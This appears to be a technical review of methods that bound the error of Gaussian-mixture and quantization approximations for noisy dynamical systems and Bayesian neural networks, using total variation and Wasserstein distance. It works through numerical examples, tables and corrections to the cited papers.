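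In the ReLU example, the cell of negative numbers adds nothing to the bound because f sends all of it to 0. On the cell from 0 to 1, f(x) can be 0.5, or five standard deviations, away from f(c), so s is 0.988 and the cell contributes almost its full probability of 0.341. The four cells give a total bound of 0.494. Dividing the range from 0 to 4 into cells of width 0.1 reduces the bound to 0.099 with 42 components, and cells of width 0.02 reduce it to 0.020 with 202 components.

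The theorem also covers non-Gaussian noise, and one of the paper's test systems has uniform noise. In that system, each component is a uniform distribution on a box, and s is 1 minus the fraction of the box that two shifted copies share. If the noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 in both coordinates, a shift of 0.06 in each leaves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the box in common, so s is 0.19.

A noise covariance that depends on the state is harder to handle, because the two Gaussians then have different covariances. The total variation distance between them has no known closed form in general, but *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye and Mehrabian, 2018) gives upper and lower bounds that are within a constant factor of each other. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, which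 has a formula for any two Gaussians. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. With equal covariances this bound is δ/2, or 0.10 for the shift of 0.02 at σ = 0.1, where the exact value is 0.080. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) gives algorithms that approximate the distance between any two Gaussians to any chosen relative accuracy in time polynomial in the dimension. However, these algorithms apply to two given Gaussians, and the theorem needs the worst case over all x in a cell.

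### When f contains a neural network

None of the paper's four test systems contains a neural network, but the theorem still applies to networks because the bound depends on f only through the largest shift ‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖ within each cell. This maximum is easy to find for a linear f, since it occurs at a corner of the cell. Finding it exactly for a network usually takes too much computation, but a proven upper bound on the shift can be used instead. Because the error function is increasing, the resulting error bound is larger but still valid.

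Linear bound propagation supplies such a number. For a cell that is a box, let U_i be the maximum over the box of the upper linear function for the output coordinate f_i, and L_i the minimum of the lower one. Then for every x in the cell

|f_i(x) − f_i(c)| ≤ r_i, where r_i is the larger of U_i − f_i(c) and f_i(c) − L_i.

If Σ is diagonal, δ is at most √(r_1²/σ_1² + … + r_d²/σ_d²), and this upper bound goes into the error function. If Σ isn't diagonal, one can add Σ^{−1/2} to the network as a last linear layer and bound the outputs of the extended network.

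An example is the small network F(x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(x) from the introduction to linear bound propagation, on the single cell from −1 to 1 with location 0 and noise of standard deviation 1. At the location F is 1, and on the cell it ranges from 0 to 2, so the true largest shift is 1 and s is at most 0.383. The upper linear function has maximum 2, which is exact. The lower one has minimum −1 or −0.25, depending on the free slope. A minimum of −1 allows a shift of up to 2, which raises s to 0.683, while −0.25 allows a shift of up to 1.25, which raises s to 0.468. All three values of s are valid, and the mixture is the same in each case, so looser linear bounds affect only the certificate.

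Smaller cells usually help, but one cut may not be enough. If we cut this cell at 0, the right half has location 0.5 and a largest shift of 0.5. The left half has location −0.5, where F is 0, but F reaches 1 at the right end, so the largest shift there is still 1. Cutting the left half at −0.5 leaves one piece on which F is constant and one with a largest shift of 0.5.

The theorem would also remain valid with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ L‖x − c‖. For F the smallest such constant is 2, which gives a shift of 1 on the cell from 0 to 1, twice the true value. Linear bounds are exact on that cell because both ReLUs are linear there. A single constant for the whole network must be large enough for its steepest part, so it overestimates the shift on cells where the network is less steep.

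### The cell outside the box

Linear bounds need a bounded region, but a Gaussian mixture spreads some probability over the whole state space. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore choose a box S that contains at least 1 − ε of the probability of P̂_t, divide it into cells, and treat everything outside it as one more cell. The largest shift may be infinite on this outer cell, but s is a total variation distance and can't exceed 1. The outer cell therefore adds at most its own probability to the bound, whatever its location.

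In the ReLU example with narrow cells, the outer cell was everything above 4 and added 0.00003. Figueiredo and colleagues choose ε much smaller than the error they are willing to accept per step, so that the outer cell adds little. They allow the box to be chosen from samples, which doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as one then computes the probability outside the box from the mixture's formula, not the samples.

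### Refining the cells

How good the bound is for a given number of components depends on where the cells are. A uniform grid spends as many cells on an improbable corner of the box as on its middle. Since the bound is a sum with one term per cell, one can see which cells contribute most and cut those. At each time step, the algorithm of Figueiredo and colleagues does the following:

1. Find the box S.
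2. Build a first grid by cutting the axes in half until each cell has a probability of about 1% (0.1% for one of the four test systems).
3. Compute the probability of each cell under P̂_t, and from that the error bound for step t + 1.
4. If the bound is too large, compute the contribution of each cell, P̂_t(R_k) · max s(x, c_k). Cut every cell whose contribution exceeds a threshold γ into 2^d equal boxes by halving each of its d sides, and go back to step 3.

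In an example with noise variance 0.1 and γ = 0.001, the first refinement cut every cell except those in the corners of the grid.

The network T(x) from the discussion of the older methods is zero except for a spike of height 5 between 0.2 and 0.3, which linearization at a few component means missed completely. This procedure detects the possible error. Let X have distribution N(0, 1), let the noise have standard deviation 0.1, and consider the cell from 0 to 1. T and its slope are both zero at the cell's centre, 0.5, but linear bound propagation with CROWN's slope rule puts T between −50 and 50 on the cell. These bounds are very loose, since the true range is 0 to 5, but they are enough to show that the linearization may be wrong there. The cell contributes its full probability, 0.341, to the error bound.

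The algorithm then cuts the cell in half. On the right half the linear bounds are exact and show that T is zero, so this half contributes nothing and the algorithm does not cut it again. The left half still contributes its full probability, 0.191. Repeated cuts narrow the search to the area around the spike, and after four rounds the contribution is down to 0.048. Reducing it much further requires cells so narrow that T changes little across them compared with the noise. With cells of width 0.0004 the largest shift is 0.02, so each of the 250 cells under the spike contributes 0.080 times its probability, for a total of about 0.003.

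The published pseudocode has a mistake in its stopping rule. For a horizon of T steps and a final error of δ, the algorithm keeps refining while the bound for step t + 1 is at least tδ/T. At t = 0 this threshold is zero, and since no bound is below zero, the loop would never end. The intended threshold is presumably (t + 1)δ/T. With five steps and δ = 0.1, the threshold would then be 0.02 after one step, 0.04 after two, and 0.10 after five. The experiments use a fixed number of refinements, so the mistake doesn't affect their results.

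The threshold γ can cause the same problem. The algorithm never splits a cell that contributes less than γ, so K such cells can together contribute an error of up to Kγ. With γ = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 cells, this error could reach 0.1. A user who wants a smaller bound has to lower γ as the number of cells grows.

### The measured bounds

Figueiredo and colleagues first tested a single step of an unstable two-dimensional system with polynomial dynamics, starting from a narrow Gaussian. The table gives the total variation bound for four noise variances, with the number of mixture components in brackets.

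| Noise variance | First grid | 1 refinement | 2 refinements | 3 refinements | 4 refinements | 5 refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 (121) | 0.011 (485) | 0.006 (1,937) | 0.003 (7,667) | 0.002 (26,288) | 0.002 (31,070) |
| 0.1 | 0.061 (124) | 0.031 (497) | 0.016 (1,982) | 0.008 (7,868) | 0.005 (30,824) | 0.003 (59,660) |
| 0.01 | 0.205 (115) | 0.107 (461) | 0.054 (1,841) | 0.027 (7,331) | 0.014 (28,997) | 0.007 (112,994) |
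| 0.001 | 0.471 (127) | 0.279 (509) | 0.151 (2,033) | 0.078 (8,108) | 0.039 (32,213) | 0.020 (127,220) |

With noise of variance 1, the first grid of 121 cells is already enough for a bound of 0.020. With variance 0.001, the same bound takes 127,220 components. (The paper's text lists standard deviations for this system that don't match these variances. The numbers fit the variances: a tenth of the variance is about a third of the standard deviation, and the bound on the first grid roughly triples from one row to the next until it gets close to its maximum of 1.)

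In the first row, the fifth refinement added fewer than 5,000 components and left the rounded bound unchanged. By then the average contribution of a cell was below 10⁻⁷, and the experiments used thresholds between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, so most cells were no longer eligible for cutting.

The second experiment compared five rounds of refinement with a uniform grid of equivalent size on four systems, each over several steps. The first system is linear and starts from two separate Gaussians, the second is the polynomial system from the table above, and the third is linear with uniform noise. The fourth is a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that steers while moving at constant speed. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading.

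| System | Steps | Refined grid, first step | Refined grid, last step | Uniform grid, first step | Uniform grid, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two starting Gaussians | 10 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.007 | 0.092 |
| Polynomial | 7 | 0.004 | 0.099 | 0.006 | 0.179 |
| Linear, uniform noise | 5 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| Dubins car | 5 | 0.028 | 0.198 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The difference is largest for the Dubins car, where the uniform grid gave no usable bound even after one step. For the system with uniform noise, the average bound over the five steps was 0.022 with either grid, although Figueiredo and colleagues say that their method substantially outperforms the uniform grid in all cases. Refinement can improve the bound less for this system because a linear f varies equally fast everywhere, so refinement can only take advantage of differences in probability between cells.

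The car is difficult partly because it moves 1.5 units per step (speed 5 with a time step of 0.3), so headings that differ by 0.1 radian lead to positions about 0.15 apart. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.24 in position and 0.1 in heading. A cell that extends 0.1 radian to either side of its centre therefore produces a shift of 0.6 standard deviations in position and 1 in heading, not counting the cell's width in the two position coordinates. The combined shift gives s = 0.44.

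Bounds of 0.04 to 0.10 after five to ten steps are still informative about the probability of most events. With the car's final bound of 0.198, the mixture's probability for an event could be wrong by almost 20 percentage points. Adams and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, later wrote that its bounds generally become uninformative at small time horizons. This seems too harsh for the first three systems at the noise levels tested, but it describes the car fairly well and would also be true of the others at lower noise.

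### How many components a given error takes

The growth in the first table follows from the Gaussian formula. In a small cell f is nearly linear, so halving the sides of the cell halves the largest shift, and s is nearly proportional to the shift. Halving the error therefore requires halving every side of every cell, which multiplies the number of components by 2^d, or 4 in two dimensions. In the row for variance 0.001, each refinement multiplied the number of components by about 4, and each refinement after the first halved the bound. The first reduced it only from 0.471 to 0.279, because s is no longer proportional to the shift when s is close to 1.

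Achieving an error of size e therefore requires a number of components proportional to (1/e)^d. Prattis and colleagues cite the same rate for the related problem of approximating a noise distribution in 2-Wasserstein distance by a mixture whose components share one covariance.

The noise level has a similar effect, because only the ratio of the shift to σ matters. If σ is 10 times smaller, the sides of the cells must also be 10 times smaller to keep the same bound, which takes 10^d times as many cells. Reducing the variance from 1 to 0.001 divides σ by 31.6, so in two dimensions the number of components should grow by a factor of 1,000. In the table, it grows from 121 to 127,220 for the same bound of 0.020, a factor of 1,051.

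Computing time grows even faster. To find the weights for the next step, the algorithm needs the probability of every cell under every component, and from the second step on there are about as many components as cells. With 127,220 of each, one time step requires 16 billion products of Gaussian probabilities. Halving the error multiplies the work by 4^d, which is 16 in two dimensions, 64 in three and 256 in four. Figueiredo and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop processor and spread this part of the computation over ten cores because it takes most of the running time. They suggest reducing the computation through mixture compression, which uses fewer components and guarantees a bound on the added error.

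For a network, one could also cut cells more selectively. Halving every side of a cell makes 2^d new cells, even if f changes along only one side. The coefficients of the linear bounds indicate how strongly the output may depend on each coordinate, so an algorithm could halve only the side that matters most and make two new cells instead. The theorem would still hold because it allows any partition.

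### Why the bound exceeds the true error

The mixtures are often much more accurate than their bounds guarantee. For the Dubins car with position noise of variance 0.001, Figueiredo and colleagues compared a simulation of the system with samples from mixtures of 2,500 to 3,000 components, made with a single refinement, and found them very close. They conclude that low noise makes a tight bound hard to obtain without making the mixture inaccurate.

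The bound can be about a thousand times larger than the true distance, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let f(x) = x, let the state have distribution N(0, 1), and let the noise have standard deviation 0.1 and each cell have length 0.1. A point can be up to 0.05 from the centre of its cell, which is half a standard deviation of the noise, so the bound is 0.197. The true next distribution is N(0, 1.01), and the total variation distance between it and the mixture is only about 0.0002.

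Little of this comes from taking the worst point of each cell. If we average s over the cell instead, the bound falls only to about 0.10. The rest comes from the absolute value in the proof. When the points of a cell are moved to its centre, the Gaussians of points in the left part shift right and those of points in the right part shift left. These shifts almost cancel in the mixture, but the proof adds up their sizes. Figueiredo and colleagues write that they are working on a bound without the maximum. By this calculation, removing the maximum would reduce the bound by a factor of about two in the example.

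The total variation bound gets worse as the noise decreases. In the example, reducing σ to 0.01 with the same cells raises the bound to 0.988. Every point still moves by at most 0.05, so the Wasserstein distance between the mixture and the true distribution is at most 0.05 at either noise level. The 2024 paper ends by naming bounds in Wasserstein distance as a possible extension.

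## Replacing Gaussians by points with a known Wasserstein error (2024 and 2025)

One can measure the Wasserstein error as soon as points replace the distribution, before adding the noise. This error has an exact formula, which involves neither the noise nor f.

### The cost of moving mass to a point

Quantization moves all the probability that P gives to a cell R_k to its location c_k, which produces the discrete distribution

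D = P(R_1) δ(c_1) + … + P(R_N) δ(c_N),

where δ(c) puts all its probability on c.

This move is itself a transport plan, since it starts from P and leaves exactly the probability P(R_k) at each c_k. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, so the cost of this plan is an upper bound. Figueiredo and colleagues state it for any cells and any locations:

W_ρ(P, D)^ρ ≤ Σ_k ∫_{R_k} ‖x − c_k‖^ρ dP(x).

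The two sides are equal if each cell consists of the points that are closer to its own location than to any other. Such cells are called Voronoi cells. To see why they give equality, consider any plan from P to D. Mass that starts at x has to end at one of the locations, because D has no mass anywhere else, so it travels at least as far as the nearest location. Every plan therefore costs at least

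∫ min_k ‖x − c_k‖^ρ dP(x),

and with Voronoi cells the plan above costs exactly this much. (A point on the boundary between two cells has two nearest locations, and it doesn't matter which one it goes to.) The argument never uses the weights of D, so no other choice of weights on the same locations would bring D closer to P.

With other cells the bound can be very loose. Let P be N(0, 1), and suppose we send the negative half to 0.798 and the positive half to −0.798. With ρ = 2, the mean squared distance moved is 2.91. Sending each half to the nearer point gives the same D, with half its probability on each point, but the mean squared distance is only 0.363.

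### One dimension

Take ρ = 2 and let π_k be the probability of cell k, μ_k the mean of P within the cell and ν_k its variance there. The average squared distance from c_k to a point of the cell is ν_k + (μ_k − c_k)², so with Voronoi cells

W_2(P, D)² = Σ_k π_k [ν_k + (μ_k − c_k)²].

For N(0, 1) and a cell from l to u, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, use the known formulas for a truncated Gaussian:

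π = Φ(u) − Φ(l),
μ = [φ(l) − φ(u)] / π,
ν = 1 + [lφ(l) − uφ(u)] / π − μ².

Suppose we replace N(0, 1) with two points. By symmetry, the cells meet at 0 and each has probability ½. The positive half has mean √(2/π) = 0.798 and variance 1 − 2/π = 0.363. Placing the points at ±0.798 makes the term (μ_k − c_k)² zero, so the squared error is 0.363 and W_2 is 0.603. Points at ±1 would give a squared error of 0.363 + 0.202² = 0.404.

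With more points, the best cells depend on the locations and the best locations depend on the cells. One can alternate between the two: put each boundary halfway between neighbouring locations, move each location to the mean of its new cell, and repeat until nothing changes. For N(0, 1) this gives:

| Number of points | Locations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | ±0.798 | 0.363 |
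| 3 | 0, ±1.224 | 0.190 |
| 4 | ±0.453, ±1.510 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0, ±0.765, ±1.724 | 0.080 |

These numbers never change, so a program can compute them once and store them.

To prove how fast the error falls, Adams and colleagues instead use evenly spaced points. They divide the range from −2√(log N) to 2√(log N) into N equal intervals and put a point in the middle of each. The squared error is then at most 4 log N / N² plus a smaller remainder, for every N ≥ 2. With ten points, the bound is 0.119, while the actual squared error is about 0.03 for evenly spaced points and 0.023 for the best placement. No placement can do better than a constant times 1/N², so even spacing is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate.

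### Why the grid follows the eigenvectors

In several dimensions the locations form a rectangular grid, with n_j values along direction j. The nearest grid point can then be found one coordinate at a time, and the squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the squared error of the grid is

v_1 e(n_1) + … + v_d e(n_d),

where v_j is the variance along direction j and e(n) is the error for n points in the table above. This holds even if the coordinates are correlated. The weights do need independent coordinates, as the cell probabilities in the total variation method did, so Adams and colleagues rotate the grid to follow the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues.

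The rotation can also reduce the error. Consider a two-dimensional Gaussian in which both coordinates have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and the eigenvectors point along the two diagonals. Four points can form the following grids:

| Grid | Original axes | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 4 × 1 | 2.79 | 1.47 |

The best of these puts all four points on a line in the direction of greatest variance, at distances of 0.91 and 3.02 on either side of the mean. Its error is 4 × 0.118 + 1 × 1 = 1.47, where the second term is the full variance in the other direction, since all four points have the same value there. Even three points on this line have a smaller error (1.76) than the 2 × 2 grid. With eight points, a 4 × 2 grid, which also uses the second direction, has an error of 0.83, compared with 1.14 for an 8 × 1 grid.

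Rotating the grid away from the eigenvectors always makes the variances along its axes more alike, so giving some axes more points than others helps less. For a given number of points, the best grid along the eigenvectors is therefore at least as good as the best grid in any other orientation.

The algorithm in the finite-network paper divides the points among the directions by looking up the possible layouts of a given size, computing the error of each, and keeping the one with the smallest error. When there are many points, e(n) is close to 2.72/n², and the error is smallest when n_j is roughly proportional to the standard deviation in direction j, which is the square root of the eigenvalue.

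A grid is not the best possible arrangement of points, but finding the best one is computationally intractable in several dimensions. Adams and colleagues compared their grids with points placed freely by a clustering algorithm, using two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures with well-separated peaks. Free placement reduced the error only slightly.

### From one Gaussian to a mixture

For a mixture with weights w_i and components G_i, Adams and colleagues quantize each component on its own grid and combine the results with the same weights. If D_i is the quantization of G_i, then

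W_2(mixture, points)² ≤ Σ_i w_i W_2(G_i, D_i)².

The proof adds up the best transport plans for the individual components. The sum is a valid plan for the mixture, but a better one may exist when components overlap, because mass from one component may be closer to another component's points.

The older splitting methods replaced N(0, 1) with the mixture ½N(−½, ¾) + ½N(½, ¾). If each component of this mixture is replaced by a point at its mean, each has a squared error of ¾, so the bound is 0.75. The true squared error is only 0.447, because the transport plan behind the bound moves the part of the left component above 0 to −½, even though ½ is nearer, and moves an equal amount of mass from the right component below 0 to ½.

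In tests on two-dimensional mixtures, the bound was exact for a single Gaussian, and the gap between the bound and the true error grew about linearly as the number of components rose to five.

### A network with random weights

Adams and colleagues developed these formulas for a problem that resembles a noisy dynamical system. In a Bayesian neural network, training produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. For a fixed input x, the layers compute

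z_1 = W_0 x + b_0,  z_{k+1} = W_k σ(z_k) + b_k,

where σ is the activation function, such as ReLU, and the weights W_k and biases b_k are random. The output is therefore random too. Earlier theory showed that it becomes Gaussian if the layers are infinitely wide and the weights are independent and identically distributed. A trained network of finite size satisfies neither condition, and Adams and colleagues found no earlier method that approximates it by a Gaussian model with an error bound.

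The layer number k plays the role of time. With Gaussian weights, z_{k+1} is exactly Gaussian given z_k, so replacing the distribution of z_k by finitely many points again gives a Gaussian mixture for z_{k+1}. The algorithm then quantizes this mixture and continues to the last layer, merging components to limit their number.

Suppose each layer has one ReLU unit, z_1 has distribution N(0, 1), the weight has distribution N(0.5, 0.04) and the bias N(0, 0.01). Two points at ±0.798 represent z_1. ReLU sends −0.798 to 0, which leaves only the bias, and the other point gives a mean of 0.5 × 0.798 and a variance of 0.04 × 0.798² + 0.01. The next layer thus has the approximate distribution

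½N(0, 0.01) + ½N(0.399, 0.035).

The components have different variances because the random weight multiplies the point.

To bound the error, feed two inputs through the same random draw of the weights. If the inputs are a distance r apart, the outputs are at most L_σ‖W‖r apart, where L_σ is a Lipschitz constant of the activation function (1 for ReLU) and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. Squaring and averaging over the weights shows that a layer multiplies a 2-Wasserstein error by at most

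L_k = L_σ √E‖W_k‖².

In the example L is √(0.5² + 0.04) = 0.539, so the error of 0.603 from the two points becomes at most 0.325. By the triangle inequality, the total error E_k then obeys

E_{k+1} ≤ L_k (E_k + q_k + m_k),

starting from E_1 = 0. Here q_k is the quantization bound for layer k and m_k is the error from merging components.

An error made at layer k goes through every later layer, so it enters the final bound multiplied by L_k L_{k+1} ⋯ L_K. Adams and colleagues use this to work out how much error is acceptable at each layer. Their example has two such layers, with L_1 = 0.5 and L_2 = 0.41, and the final error should be at most 0.2. If each layer may contribute half of that, the first may have an error of 0.1/(0.5 × 0.41) = 0.49 and the second 0.1/0.41 = 0.24. The first distribution has variance 0.8. Its best two-point approximation has an error of 0.54, which is too large,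 but three points reduce the error to 0.39, which is small enough. (The paper uses five points and gives their error as 0.23, but for this variance the formula gives 0.25.) Since the quantization error goes to zero as the number of points grows, the bound can be brought below any target, provided that merging contributes less than the target.

The method also handles several inputs at once by stacking their outputs into one vector and passing them through the same weights. This preserves the correlations between outputs and explains why the paper's title refers to Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

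### Simulated and guaranteed errors for networks

Adams and colleagues tested the method on trained networks, using ten points per component and at most five components per layer after merging. They divided the Wasserstein distance by the root-mean-square size of the approximate output. The table gives averages over 100 test inputs, and the simulation estimates use 1,000 samples from each distribution.

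| Data and random layers | Simulated relative error | Guaranteed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm (regression), one hidden layer of 128 units | 0.0001 | 0.042 |
| Kin8nm, two hidden layers of 128 | 0.0002 | 0.46 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), one hidden layer of 128 | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 128 | 0.0013 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), two hidden layers of 128 after fixed convolutional layers | 0.049 | 2.4 |
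| MNIST, one hidden layer of 64 with dropout | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Adding a layer worsens the error bound far more than the approximation itself. For MNIST, the bound is about 90 times the simulated error with one hidden layer and about 350 times with two. For CIFAR-10, the relative bound is above 1, so it provides little information. The relative distance between the approximate distribution and a point mass at 0 is exactly 1, so a bound above 1 doesn't rule out that the true output is always zero.

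Much of the looseness comes from the factor L_k. E‖W‖² generally can't be computed exactly, so Adams and colleagues bound its square root by the norm of the mean matrix plus the square root of the summed variances of all the weights. For a 128 × 128 matrix of independent weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, this gives 12.8, although the norm of such a matrix is typically about 2.3. The bound is more than five times too large after one such layer, and these factors multiply over several layers.

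The simulated errors are small partly because the relative error divides by the size of the output, including its mean, and the random spread of these networks is often tiny in comparison. Plots for the two-layer MNIST network show output coordinates near −80 with a total variance of roughly 0.15 or less, so a single point at the mean would already have a relative error below 0.005 there. Adams and colleagues say that the simulated error was always below 0.01 for the networks with Gaussian weights, but three of the twelve in their table exceed this, the largest being 0.049 for CIFAR-10.

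Dropout networks, which switch units off at random, are harder because their output distribution has many separate peaks. For the dropout network in the table, allowing 10,000 components instead of ten reduced the guaranteed error from 0.94 to 0.36.

Placing the points in a cross along the eigenvectors, rather than in a grid, lowered the simulated error for almost every network, but the cross has no tractable formal bound. The grid method usually takes a few tenths of a second per input on a laptop.

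When the network is the closed-loop map f of a dynamical system, its weights are fixed, so one can compute f(c) exactly for a location c, however many layers f has. One therefore needs to quantize the state only once per time step. The error after applying f still needs a bound, but that bound doesn't have to be a product of one norm per layer.

### Software for overlapping and unequal components

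Quantizing every component separately wastes points when many components lie close together, as they do in a mixture with one component per cell. The network paper by Adams and his Delft group deals with this by merging components first. *Quantization of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Alwash, 2025), a master's thesis from the same group, instead clusters samples from the mixture to find dense regions, builds a local grid around each, and sends all the remaining mass to one outer location. The samples determine only where the grids go, and the error bound comes from the mixture's formula.

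The outer region matters more for the Wasserstein error than for total variation, where it could add no more than its probability. Under N(0, 1), the region beyond ±4 has probability 0.00006, but moving that mass to 0 adds 0.0011 to the squared Wasserstein error, because the mass is weighted by the square of the distance it moves.

*discretize_distributions* (Adams, Alwash and Laurenti, 2025) implements these ideas in a Python package. The package first groups the mixture's components according to which peak of the mixture's density their means belong to. The next step depends on the covariances in each group.

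If all the covariance matrices in a group have the same eigenvectors, the package places a single grid for the whole group, based on a Gaussian approximation at the peak. The number of grid points is proportional to the group's weight. Each component's probability in each box then has a simple formula. For a mixture that forms a single group, the squared error is exactly the weighted sum of the component errors, because every point moves to its nearest location regardless of which component it came from. The printed formula omits the weights, but the equality needs them. In the example ½N(−½, ¾) + ½N(½, ¾), two shared points at ±0.803 give a squared error of 0.355. Two separate points, one per component, gave a bound of 0.75 and a true squared error of 0.447.

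Systems with additive Gaussian noise always fall into this case, because every component has covariance Σ.

If the eigenvectors differ, no rectangular grid aligns with all the components, so the package makes a separate grid for each one, with a number of points proportional to the component's weight. It then merges redundant points within the group. In a demonstration with three components and two peaks, grouping gave an error bound of 0.47 with 19 points, while separate grids gave 0.46 with 29.

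Adams and colleagues report the following 2-Wasserstein errors for seven mixtures:

| Mixture | Components | Dimensions | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | 2 | 2 | 0.467 | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| Four peaks | 4 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.367 | 0.127 | 0.045 |
| Filtering example | 10 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Starting distribution from Terejanu and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
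| Double spiral | 8 | 2 | 0.0141 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Layer of a Bayesian network | 1 | 256 | 0.325 | 0.211 | 0.147 | 0.101 |
| Singular covariances | 4 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.015 |

Most runs took between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds on a laptop, and the 256-dimensional example took up to 2.8 seconds. The time hardly depends on the number of points because the package looks up the grid layouts and one-dimensional locations in stored tables.

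In the first two rows, using a hundred times as many points reduces the error by a factor of eight or nine. This is about what a two-dimensional grid should give, since it has ten times as many points along each direction. Adams and colleagues describe the errors as approaching a rate of log N / N², but that is the rate for the squared error in one dimension. At that rate, the errors for the two one-dimensional mixtures should fall about tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 points, but they barely change. A likely cause is the shared grid, which follows the Gaussian approximation at a peak and may leave too few points for mass farther out. The reported errors are still usable as bounds, but adding points doesn't always reduce them.

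The 256-dimensional example works because nearly all of its variance lies in a few directions. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, a grid of 10,000 points can have two or more values along at most 13 directions. Each of the other 243 directions has only one value and adds its whole variance to the squared error. The total error is 0.101, so the variances of those 243 directions add up to at most about 0.01. If the variance were spread evenly over all 256 directions, 10,000 points would remove only about 3% of the squared error.

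## Bounding one step through the network with linear relaxations (2025)

Quantization replaces the state distribution P with a discrete distribution D at a known Wasserstein distance. The system then applies f, which can shrink or enlarge that distance, so prediction requires a bound on the distance between f#P and f#D. Noise can't increase this distance, because adding the same random vector to two points leaves the distance between them unchanged.

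Figueiredo and colleagues proved two such bounds in their 2025 paper on Wasserstein distance. The first applies when we know P exactly, as we do at the start. The second covers every distribution within a given distance of P, and we need it for later steps because P is by then only an approximation.

### When the input distribution is known

A norm linearization limits how far apart f can send a point and the location that stands for it. For the cell R_k with location c_k, it is a pair of nonnegative numbers (α_k, β_k) such that

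‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖^ρ ≤ α_k ‖x − c_k‖^ρ + β_k  for every x in R_k.

With ρ = 2, α_k acts like a squared slope, and β_k is an allowance that doesn't depend on the distance from c_k. Let π_k = P(R_k), and let q_k = ∫_{R_k} ‖x − c_k‖^ρ dP(x) be the cell's contribution to the quantization error. Theorem 5.2 of the paper is

W_ρ(f#P, f#D)^ρ ≤ Σ_k (α_k q_k + π_k β_k).

To prove it, draw X from P and let C be the location of its cell. Then f(X) has distribution f#P and f(C) has distribution f#D, so the pair describes a transport plan between the two. The plan costs

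Σ_k ∫_{R_k} ‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖^ρ dP(x),

and inserting the norm linearization gives the theorem. Mass from R_k only ever goes to f(c_k), which is why the pair has to hold only inside R_k.

For example, take N(0, 1), the two best points ±0.798 and ReLU, with ρ = 2. On the negative cell f is zero, so α and β are both 0. On the positive cell f(x) = x, so α = 1 and β = 0. The squared quantization error is 0.363, and only the half from the positive cell remains, so the bound is √0.182 = 0.426. Using ReLU's global Lipschitz constant of 1 would give 0.603. Adams and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that a local Lipschitz constant for each cell can replace the global one of an activation function.

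In their proof, Figueiredo and colleagues say that the plan is optimal when the cells are Voronoi cells. It is optimal before f is applied, but may not be afterwards. For example, let P put half its probability on −½ and half on ½, let the locations be −1 and 1, and let f send −1 and ½ to 0, and −½ and 1 to 1. Then f#P and f#D are the same distribution, but the plan moves all the mass by 1. The theorem still holds because it needs only an upper bound.

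### When the input distribution is uncertain

Suppose we know only that the true distribution Q lies within a Wasserstein distance θ of P. The set of all such Q is an ambiguity ball with centre P and radius θ. Slopes within the cells where P has probability are no longer enough, because Q can have probability outside them.

The spike network T(x) from the discussion of the older methods is an extreme case. It is zero up to x = 0.2 and rises to 5 at x = 0.25. Let P be a point mass at 0, and let θ = 0.01 and ρ = 2. On a small cell around 0, α = β = 0 is a valid pair. But Q can have 0.16% of its probability at 0.25, because its distance from P is then √0.0016 × 0.25 = 0.01. T maps 0.25 to 5, so the distance between f#P and f#Q is √0.0016 × 5 = 0.2, which is 20 times the input error.

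Theorem 5.1 therefore requires each pair (α_k, β_k) to hold for every x in the state space. The bound is

sup_Q W_ρ(f#Q, f#D)^ρ ≤ α_max (θ + θ_d)^ρ + Σ_k π_k β_k,

where the supremum runs over the ambiguity ball, α_max is the largest α_k, and θ_d = (Σ_k q_k)^{1/ρ} bounds the quantization error. In the spike example θ_d is 0, and the smallest α for the location 0 with β = 0 is (5/0.25)² = 400. The theorem gives √(400 × 0.0001) = 0.2, exactly the error of the worst Q.

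The proof starts from the triangle inequality, which puts Q within θ + θ_d of D. We take an optimal transport plan from Q to D and apply f to both ends of each move. The transport cost per unit of mass from f(x) to f(c_k) is at most α_k‖x − c_k‖^ρ + β_k for any x. The plan sends a total mass of π_k to c_k, so the β terms sum to Σ_k π_k β_k. The α terms sum to at most α_max times the transport cost of the original plan. We have to use the largest α because we don't know which c_k receives the mass that travels far.

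Figueiredo and colleagues reach the same formula through Lagrangian duality, with a multiplier λ on the transport cost. If mass can come from arbitrarily far away, any λ below α_max allows an infinite error, so the smallest λ that keeps the error finite is α_max. In a bounded state space, a smaller λ may be enough, which would tighten the bound.

As θ shrinks to 0, the second bound does not converge to the first. In the ReLU example, the location −0.798 also needs α = 1 when x can take any value, because the ratio of ReLU(x) to x + 0.798 approaches 1 as x grows. The second bound therefore tends to 0.603 rather than 0.426. At θ = 0.1 it is 0.703.

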